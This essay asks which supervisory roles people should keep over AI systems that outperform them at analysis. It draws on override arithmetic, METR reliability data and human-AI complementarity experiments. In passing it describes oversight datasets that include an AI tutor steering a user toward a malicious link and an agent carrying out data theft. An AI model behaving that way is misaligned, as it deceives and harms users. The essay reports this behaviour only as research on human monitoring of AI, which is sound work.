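# Where humans should supervise AI systems that outperform them on analysis

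## What supervising a stronger analyst involves

A person supervises an AI system when they are responsible for its work. The supervisor may read every output, like a clerk who signs each decision, or none, like a manager who only looks at last month's error rate. A supervisor who checks individual outputs and can change them is a reviewer, and when a reviewer replaces the AI's answer with their own, that is an override. Organisations have traditionally had the more competent party check the less competent one, as a senior accountant checks a trainee. But on many analysis tasks, the AI system is now more accurate than the person who checks it. An analysis task involves estimating, predicting, classifying or calculating from data, where someone can in principle score the answer as right or wrong.

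A checker who is less accurate than an AI system can still remove some of its errors, because the two may make different mistakes. The checker can also add errors by overturning correct answers. A hypothetical insurance office, for example, approves or refuses 10,000 claims a month. An AI system deciding alone is right on 94% of them and makes 600 mistakes a month, while the office's staff deciding alone would be right on 88% and make 1,200. The office can eventually score both, because the truth about each claim comes out later through appeals, investigations and repair bills.

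Suppose the staff now review every AI decision before the letter goes out. Of these decisions, 9,400 are right and 600 are wrong, but the staff don't know which. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the right ones, they add 94 errors and have to catch 94 of the 600 wrong ones (about 16%) to break even. If they wrongly overturn 5%, they add 470 errors and have to catch 78%. Breaking even is harder with a more accurate AI. At 99% accuracy, wrongly overturning 1% of the right decisions adds 99 errors, so the staff have to catch 99 of the 100 wrong ones. Reviewers could still break even, but the pooled experiments that Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggest that they often don't when the AI outperforms them.

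### Six supervisory roles

What people call supervision includes at least six jobs worth distinguishing, and reviewing is only one of them. In a small office, one person may do several.

| Role | Example in the claims office | What the role demands |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | A director decides that refusing a valid claim is three times as bad as paying an invalid one | Knowing what the office wants |
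| Approving single outputs | A claims handler reads each decision and signs it before the letter goes out | Telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones |
| Handling exceptions | A specialist takes over a claim for a vintage boat, which resembles nothing in the system's records | Deciding unusual cases without much help |
| Auditing samples | Each month an auditor reworks a random 200 of the automated decisions | Establishing the truth slowly, with more time and documents |
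| Monitoring outcomes | An analyst tracks refusals, complaints and successful appeals, and notices that refusals have doubled in one district | Statistics, and a sense of what is normal |
| Holding the power to stop the system | The operations manager can send all claims back to the staff after a faulty software update | Authority, and staff who can take the load |

Only the role of approving single outputs requires a person to second-guess a stronger analyst case after case, usually from the same file the AI used. The director who decides how heavily to count a wrongful refusal does not have to outperform the AI, because the data contains no correct answer for it to find. The auditor might do worse than the AI on a first reading and still find the truth with two more hours and a call to the repair shop.

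Margondai and colleagues make a related distinction within "judgment", between the ability to specify goals and payoffs and the ability to evaluate somebody else's output. They recommend assigning people to specification, exceptions, evaluation and accountability, and openly automating the rest. That seems right as a starting point, but "evaluation" still covers both the handler who signs every letter and the auditor who checks a sample, and the case for the auditor is much stronger.

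A person who approves outputs or handles exceptions is commonly said to be "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until that person has acted, as when no letter leaves the claims office without a signature. Someone who monitors outcomes or holds the stop switch is "on the loop", because the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Neither phrase fits goal-setting or auditing well, since goal-setting happens before the loop starts to run and auditing mostly happens after a decision has gone out. Neither phrase implies that the person achieves anything either, since a handler who signs 400 letters a day without reading them is still in the loop.

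### Fitts, Meehl and Bainbridge

The problem is much older than current AI. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) described four degrees of human participation in a future air-traffic system. The first was fully automatic control, which left people only production and maintenance. The second was automatic control with a human monitor who takes over in emergencies, which is more or less what "on the loop" now means. The third was a semi-automatic system in which people routinely perform certain critical functions. The fourth was control by people, with better computers and displays to help them.

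To choose among these, the report compared what people and machines each do better. It rated people higher on detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience at the right moment, and inductive reasoning (forming a new principle from many observations). It rated machines higher on speed, power, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once.

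The comparison became known as the Fitts list. The report also concluded that people grow bored and inattentive when little happens, and that someone who has not followed the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. Fitts and colleagues therefore counted monitoring among "the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. They proposed as a working principle that "machines should monitor humans", such as with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this principle in particular.

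The American psychologist Paul Meehl studied accuracy rather than alertness. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' informal forecasts with those of a statistical formula. A later meta-analysis, Aegisdottir (2006), counted 20 studies and put the formula as at least as accurate in 19 of them. In several of those studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a newer meta-analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

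So a stronger analyst need not be sophisticated, but this result has conditions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a theoretical justification for it and points out that Meehl's prediction problems involve a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. The invented claims office meets both conditions, with two outcomes and a digital file. An office whose best evidence is a handler's memory of a telephone call at least partly fails the second condition.

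Meehl's comparison doesn't settle what the person should do once the formula has proved more accurate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses that situation in process plants and cockpits. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, and the operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator gets these tasks because they are left over, not because people are good at them. They tend to be the hardest part of the work, and the operator has less practice than before.

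Her argument about checking goes step by step:

1. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, on more dimensions and with more exact criteria.
2. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable.
3. But the firm may have installed the computer precisely because human judgment was not good enough for this decision. In that case the person has no sound basis for preferring their own view when the two differ.

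Bainbridge called the resulting job "an impossible task". She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

In a claims office, this applies with full force to a handler who must approve each decision within minutes and has no facts that the AI lacks. It applies much less to someone who reviews the results six months later, when the appeals and invoices are in and counting the AI's mistakes takes no superior judgment. Unlike a plant operator dealing with a fault, many organisations that use AI for analysis can wait that long, at least to learn how good the system is.

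### AI on analysis tasks in 2026

All this matters only where the AI outperforms its human supervisors at analysis. The evidence that it does is good in mathematics but weaker in medicine, where the headline numbers are larger than the studies support.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, offers one of the cleanest comparisons because its problems are new each year. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard with 28 of 42 points, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had computed for days. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants. Margondai and colleagues give this result more weight than most because outsiders certified it. They also cite the 2026 edition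 of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey, which concluded that leading models meet or exceed human performance in competition mathematics and on doctoral-level science questions.

AI systems have also improved quickly at working with data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on the same tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives their success rates on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. One task was symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. Opus 4.5 never solved it, while Opus 4.6 solved it in 83% of attempts. On four machine-learning research tasks, the rates rose from between 0% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Both models failed every attempt at one other task. Symbolic regression is close to the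 inductive reasoning that the 1951 report reserved for people. These results cover only a handful of tasks and compare the models with each other, not with human analysts.

Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which physicians working without GPT-4 reached a median score of 74% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians with GPT-4 reached 76%, and GPT-4 alone reached 92%. The two groups of physicians did not differ significantly. A 2025 study found a wider gap between physicians and AI. An AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The 2025 result deserves much less weight than its size suggests, because the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or ask a colleague, journal editors tend to publish extreme cases, and researchers with ties to Microsoft were evaluating a Microsoft system. The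 2024 experiment is more useful for designing supervision because it also tested physicians working with the AI, and they scored far below the AI alone.

Newer systems have since replaced most of the ones tested, so these results probably understate what a 2026 model can do on the same tests. Margondai and colleagues note that several human advantages from 2023 and 2024 narrowed or disappeared while they were writing.

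### Average success and reliability

A high average can still hide a system that nobody should leave alone. METR's main measure shows the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs the agent on it several times, and fits a curve along which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

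p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, so someone who can accept failure half the time could hand over tasks that take an expert about a working day and a half. The 80% horizon is only a little over one hour, which is the limit for someone who can accept one failure in five. The ratio between the two horizons corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. Extending the same curve to 94%, the accuracy of the invented claims system, gives a horizon of about seven minutes, though this extrapolation deserves little trust. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

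The gap between the two horizons also depends on how the curve is fitted. Models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and these failures flatten the curve. When METR's analyst refitted it as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. This narrowed the gap from more than tenfold to about fourfold. For a supervisor, the failures may matter more than the correction, because they show that a model can get easy cases wrong. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizons do not transfer directly to insurance or medicine. In May 2026 METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the chart and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

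An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. The claims office likewise cannot tell from a 94% average how its 600 monthly errors are distributed. They may fall mostly in one kind of claim, such as water damage, which the office can then give to a specialist. Or they may be spread thinly across all claims, in which case no rule based on the kind of claim will find them.

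## Measuring whether a person adds anything

An organisation can find out whether a human check helps by comparing three judgments of the same cases: the person's alone, the AI's alone, and the one they reach together. It scores each against what turned out to be true. The person working alone has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, or their score will partly reflect the AI's judgment. The cases have to be the same because if staff get the hardest claims and the AI gets the rest, the difference in their scores will mostly reflect how hard the claims were.

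An office that doesn't test the AI on its own can easily misjudge whether its staff add anything. If staff score 88% without the AI and 92% with it, combining them looks like a clear improvement, even though the AI would have scored 94% alone.

### Opportunity and override risk

The invented claims office knows that its AI is right on 94% of claims and its staff on 88%. These two figures don't tell it how many of the AI's 600 monthly errors the staff could correct, which could be anything from none to all of them. To find out, the office has to compare the two sets of answers claim by claim:

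| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 8,400 | 1,000 | 9,400 |
| **AI wrong** | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| **Total** | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 |

The opportunity is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person, judging alone, is right. Here it is 400 claims, or 4%. The override risk is the share in which the AI is right and the person, judging alone, is wrong, which here is 1,000 claims, or 10%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use both measures and derive from them the most that routing could gain. Routing means deciding case by case whether the AI's answer stands or a person decides. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either party had it:

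- AI alone = both right + only the AI right = 84% + 10% = 94%
- Staff alone = both right + only the staff right = 84% + 4% = 88%
- Perfect routing = both right + only the AI right + only the staff right = 98%

Perfect routing therefore beats the AI by the opportunity and beats the staff by the override risk. Whichever party is better overall is also the one with more cases that only it gets right, so the gain over the better party is the smaller of the two shares:

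gain = min(opportunity, override risk) = min(4%, 10%) = 4 points

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Choosing between their answers can achieve this only if each is sometimes right when the other is wrong.

The opportunity also depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's. If the staff's errors were independent of the AI's, the staff would be right on 88% of the 600 claims the AI gets wrong, or 528 claims. They are right on only 400, because they tend to get the same claims wrong as the AI. Shi and colleagues write the opportunity as P(person right) × P(AI wrong) − C, where C is the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected by chance. For the claims office, C is 2% − 0.72% = 1.28%, so the opportunity is 5.28% − 1.28% = 4% of claims.

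No real office has a perfect rule for deciding when to use the staff's answer instead of the AI's, and a crude rule does harm. If the staff override the AI in all 1,400 disagreements, they correct 400 errors and introduce 1,000, so the office makes 600 more errors than the AI would alone. When both kinds of error are equally serious, an override helps only if the person is more likely to be right than wrong, and the staff are right in 29% of these disagreements. They would therefore have to override selectively. If they overrode the AI in 300 of the disagreements and were right in 200, the office would make 100 fewer errors than the AI alone.

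The table shows what the staff conclude on their own, but they may conclude something different when they can see the AI's answer. The office therefore also has to test the staff and the AI together, and it should count corrected and introduced errors separately. A joint accuracy of 94% could mean that the reviewers changed nothing, or that they corrected 300 errors and introduced 300 new ones.

A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 40 from the opportunity cell, and the office could conclude that the cell's true share is between 2.8% and 5.2%. That sample is large enough to decide whether a reviewer is worth considering, but far too small to detect a gain of half a percentage point, which would be only five claims.

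### Experiments up to mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two combined, though it now mostly describes an earlier generation of AI. The researchers started from 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported all three scores. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and covered 106 experiments with 370 results. To make different tasks comparable, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

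On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (+0.64). An organisation that only measured its staff before and after adopting AI would therefore have seen an improvement and missed that the AI did better by itself. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the work, Vaccaro suggested that many organisations may be overestimating their current systems in this way.

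The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, at +0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI, at −0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows the contrast well:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
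| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. That fits the hotel review results, where people were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and had little basis for choosing between their own view and the AI's. The meta-analysis didn't test this explanation, however. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

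The effect also varied by type of task, with a loss of 0.27 when people chose from fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when they created something. The difference between the two types was significant, but the gain rested on only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero. Analysis tasks mostly belong with those where people choose from fixed options.

The average deserves little weight today, because every experiment predates the current generation of models and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. It matters more that the results depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger, because the AI has since become the stronger one on many analysis tasks.

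Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions. The estimated effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. Where people also saw explanations from the AI, it was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

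This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither overall estimate was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the ten studies may explain the difference. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues could follow people from case to case, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Doing so raises the joint score towards the AI's own, but to exceed it, people must recognise the AI's errors. Still, an office that tests its reviewers in their first week is testing beginners, so it should repeat the test once they have seen how a few hundred of their decisions turned out.

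### Two tests from 2026

Research with newer models has started to measure the opportunity directly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested knowledge, fact-finding or the reading of long texts, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the humans were 420 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The researchers dropped one set of 300 questions from the routing experiments because the model answered 98.3% of its test questions correctly, leaving almost nothing for a person to correct.

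On the 952 questions reserved for testing, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of human raters scored 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that sent exactly those questions to the raters would have gained about nine points. The best routing rule tested reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or roughly four questions. The rules left between 93% and 99% of questions to the model, partly because its confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

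Even the 0.4 points may be noise. Xu and colleagues estimate that their test had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Such a test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so it could hardly distinguish an effect of 0.4 points from none. The opportunity of 8.9% is more informative.

They also tried two ways of helping the raters on the 122 test questions the model was least confident about. In the first, called top-2 assistance, raters saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions on those questions 61% of the time.

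The second method, subtask delegation, had the model split a question into parts, answer the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. This helped on fact-finding questions, which divide into separate lookups. It failed on all 17 questions about suspicious assistants. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, but included none for checking whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

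Shi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran a larger test in July and August 2026. In it, 416 raters gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, all related to the oversight of AI. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A vote among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the override risk), so perfect routing between them would have reached 78.0%.

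That is a large opportunity, but the researchers chose tasks that left room for one. They only included datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a dataset because AI already did too well on it. In a claims office whose AI is right 94% of the time, the opportunity can't exceed 6%.

The results are more encouraging for human checkers when the alternative is a second AI. If each test question had gone to whichever member of a pair would answer it correctly, pairing people with either model would have reached 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, against 74.9% for pairing the two models. The raters were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Higher accuracy alone is therefore not a good enough reason for an office to replace its human checker with a second model.

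Shi and colleagues adapted both assistance methods. In the first, raters now saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a rationale but without the model's confidence, so that they would not simply pick the answer it was most confident in. In the second, Gemini now explained why each subtask mattered to the question, filled in the subtasks it was confident about, and could split unresolved ones further. The table gives the accuracy of the three-rater votes.

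| | Three candidates from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, while the raters' ability to correct the model dropped by two fifths or more. For Sonnet, this cut the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another listed candidate was right, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one 11% of the time. The subtasks often left people little to do, and on a cultural knowledge dataset Gemini had already filled in 96% of them.

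These comparisons have weaknesses. The records don't show that the researchers assigned raters to conditions at random. On two datasets, the models being scored could search the web while the assistants shown to raters could not, which may explain part of a 26-point drop on fact-finding questions. But Xu and colleagues had also found that showing people the model's answers helped mainly where the model was right. An office should therefore get its reviewers' own judgments before showing them the model's answers, at least while it is measuring whether the reviewers add anything.

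Routing did no better than in the earlier test. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Some pairings did better, such as Sonnet with unassisted raters, which reached about 68% across all test questions against 67.0% for Sonnet alone, a gain of about one point out of a possible twelve.

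### How the measurement goes wrong

An office can run all three comparisons and still get a misleading table. Often this is because outcomes are visible only for cases that an earlier decision let through, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. In the invented claims office, every claim's correct outcome is eventually known, but in a real one a refused customer who never appeals may leave no evidence that the refusal was wrong. If the staff made the original decisions and the office counts every unchallenged refusal as correct, the staff will look better than they are, and an AI that would have paid those claims will look worse. Once the AI makes the decisions, the same bias will make it look better than it is.

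The problem is visible when the share of cases with a known outcome differs between approvals and refusals. Dropping the unknown cases doesn't solve it, because the refused claims may differ from the paid ones in ways the file doesn't record. It is better to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever the original decision was. Until then, the office can work out the best and worst case. Suppose it knows who was right in 1,100 of its 1,400 disagreements, and the staff were right in 300 of these. The staff were then right in 21% of all disagreements if they were wrong in every unknown case, and in 43% if they were right in every unknown case. Both figures are below half, so overriding the system at every disagreement would be a mistake.

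Published results may also not apply to the people who will do the reviewing. Both 2026 tests used lay raters, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts could produce very different results on specialist questions. In the older experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, but that is weak evidence about a claims handler who has twenty years of experience and can make phone calls. The people tested without assistance may also have used AI, since Xu and colleagues let their unassisted raters consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. An office should test its own reviewers with their usual files and workload, and record whether they used AI.

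The evaluation should also use as many raters per question as the real work will. In Shi and colleagues' data, single raters got 71.2% of the fact-finding test questions right, and votes of three got 80.4%. At one stage, leftover data gave the unassisted side about seven raters per question against three for the assisted sides, which was enough to reverse the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, the software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none from the subtask condition. The researchers caught both errors, and anyone could have found them by counting the valid answers in each condition.

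The records used to score the AI and the staff can also be wrong. Suppose each claim at the claims office has two possible answers, and the records are wrong at random in 10% of cases. The AI's measured accuracy falls from 94% to 85.2% and the staff's from 88% to 80.4%, so the AI's lead shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. The opportunity, meaning the share of claims where the AI is wrong and the staff are right, appears to rise from 4% to 4.6%, because in some cases the AI's correct answer is scored as an error and the staff's wrong answer as correct. If the records come from the staff's own earlier decisions, the distortion in their favour will be larger.

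Bad records increase the number of claims in the cell where both parties are wrong, in this example from 200 to 1,020. When a person and an AI independently give the same answer and the record contradicts both, someone should check the record. One dataset used for the suspicious-behaviour questions in the 2026 tests counted an AI agent as deceptive only if its hidden task succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues also examined one transcript on which assisted raters had supposedly trusted the model's verdict of "suspicious" too much, and found that it did contain the data theft the model had described. A claims office can check its records by having two experienced people independently rework a sample of cases, without knowing who gave which answer, and noting how often they disagree.

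Finally, averages can hide the cases in which a person improves the decision. One of the datasets in the larger test asks whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction. In one group of simple, explicit instructions, the raters refused 63 that Sonnet would have carried out, and they were right about 48 of them (76%). In the few cases where Sonnet refused and the raters would have gone ahead, Sonnet was usually right. When the raters refused instructions that Gemini would have carried out, they were right in 20 of 34 cases. So a rule that lets a person veto an action, but not permit one the AI has refused, might work there, even though letting the person override the AI at every disagreement might not. The claims office can split its 1,400 disagreements the same way, by what the AI had decided and by type of claim.

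Anyone who splits a table of results in enough ways will find a pattern that arose by chance or holds only for the cases at hand. Xu and colleagues had noticed several patterns that looked useful, such as people doing better on simple web lookups and at recognising emotional manipulation. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which decided from each question's text whether a person or the AI should answer it. On the new datasets, this routing scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It did significantly better than the AI on one deception dataset and significantly worse on cultural knowledge. An office that finds its staff are better on storm damage should check this on the next month's claims before changing who decides them.

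## Which tasks should keep a person in charge

Comparing the staff with the AI on past claims shows which of them is more accurate, but only on decisions whose correct answer eventually comes out. A claims office also makes decisions of other kinds, such as how generous to be, and even a very accurate system may lack a fact that a handler knows. Before handing over a task, the office can put six questions to it:

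1. Does the person know something relevant that the AI doesn't?
2. Is the goal itself unsettled, or a matter of values?
3. Is there no correct answer to learn from or to score against?
4. Are the cases unlike those on which the office tested the system, or is someone trying to deceive it?
5. Would an error be severe or impossible to undo?
6. Must someone answer for the decision to the people it affects?

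Answering yes to any of these six questions is a reason to keep a person in charge of some part of the task. Which part depends on the question, but the person should seldom have to approve every output, because that would mean second-guessing a stronger analyst. If all six answers are no, the office can let the AI decide, audit a random sample of its decisions, and make sure somebody can stop the system.

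### Private information and broken legs

The best reason to let a person change an individual answer is that they have private information, meaning they know something relevant that the AI doesn't. This can make a weaker analyst right where a stronger one is wrong. Paul Meehl, whose comparisons mostly favoured formulas over clinicians, gave the standard example. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it. Anyone who knows about the injury can work out that the professor probably won't go, so they should ignore the formula in this case.

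The example works because the fact is rare, certain, nearly decisive and missing from the formula. Most facts that make people want to override a system are weaker. The claims AI decides 9,400 of 10,000 claims correctly and 600 wrongly, so before a handler notices anything, the odds are about 16 to 1 that a given decision is right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a new fact justifies an override only if it is at least 16 times as common among the wrong decisions as among the right ones.

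Suppose handlers notice that the customer sounded nervous on the phone in 120 of the 600 wrong decisions and in 940 of the 9,400 right ones. Nervousness is twice as common among the AI's errors, so it is evidence of an error. Yet overriding the AI whenever a customer sounds nervous would correct 120 errors and add 940. Now suppose that in 30 of the wrong decisions and 5 of the right ones, a plumber tells the handler that the pipe burst before the policy began. Overriding the AI in those cases would correct 30 errors and add 5. The more accurate the AI, the stronger the evidence needed to justify overriding it. At 99% accuracy, a fact would have to be more than 99 times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones for overriding to reduce errors.

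To a busy handler, both facts look like good reasons to overrule the system, which is partly why people see broken legs too often. People are also good at inventing reasons. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) sat in on meetings where companies reviewed their sales forecasts. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, they describe how forecasters find a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. A forecaster might say that sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that customers hadn't done so before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high.

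A person who knows a relevant fact that the AI lacks may still be missing facts that the AI has. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. The person and the machine each observe only some features of a case, so each treats some different cases as identical. In one example, a shopping agent has data on how an item's price compares with the market, while the customer knows how urgently they need it. The customer has to decide whether to hand over the purchase without seeing the market data, so they can only go by how well the agent does on average in cases that look the same to them. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the machine that is most accurate on its own can perform far worse with a person than one designed for the cases people hand over.

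In a claims office, the cheapest solution is usually to add the fact that only the employee knows to the file and let the AI decide again. Meehl's formulas couldn't use a note about a telephone call, but a current language model can read one. The office should test whether the AI gives such notes the right weight by running it on the same past claims with and without them. If it does, the office no longer needs to keep a person in charge for this reason. A person would still handle the exceptions, when nobody can write the fact down in time or the office isn't allowed to share it with the AI.

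### What happened when people overrode the system

Bail judges offer the most careful field test of private information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A simple tool added up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended release or detention. The judges also saw facts that the tool ignored, such as details of the charge and notes about mental illness. They overrode the tool in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

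A judge who overrides the tool may want to release more people, which is a difference in policy rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. If they had only calculated the best and worst cases, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

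The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the tool.

Those 10% had about as much experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

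Letting only an employer's best people override the AI is sensible in principle but hard to do. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably, and seniority did not help identify them. The judges also had little information that the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so someone who spends an hour inspecting a flooded kitchen may have more to add.

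Recruiters who interview applicants have more private information than these judges, but their overrides did no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days.

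Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after testing began. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the rate.

A manager might make many exceptions because that month's green applicants happened to be weak. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though the second estimate is noisy. Managers also did not seem to be choosing more productive workers who would leave sooner, since in the firms that measured output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher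 output.

Still, nobody assigned exception rates at random, and the data don't show which applicants turned down an offer. These managers rarely worked with the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' own impressions to be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

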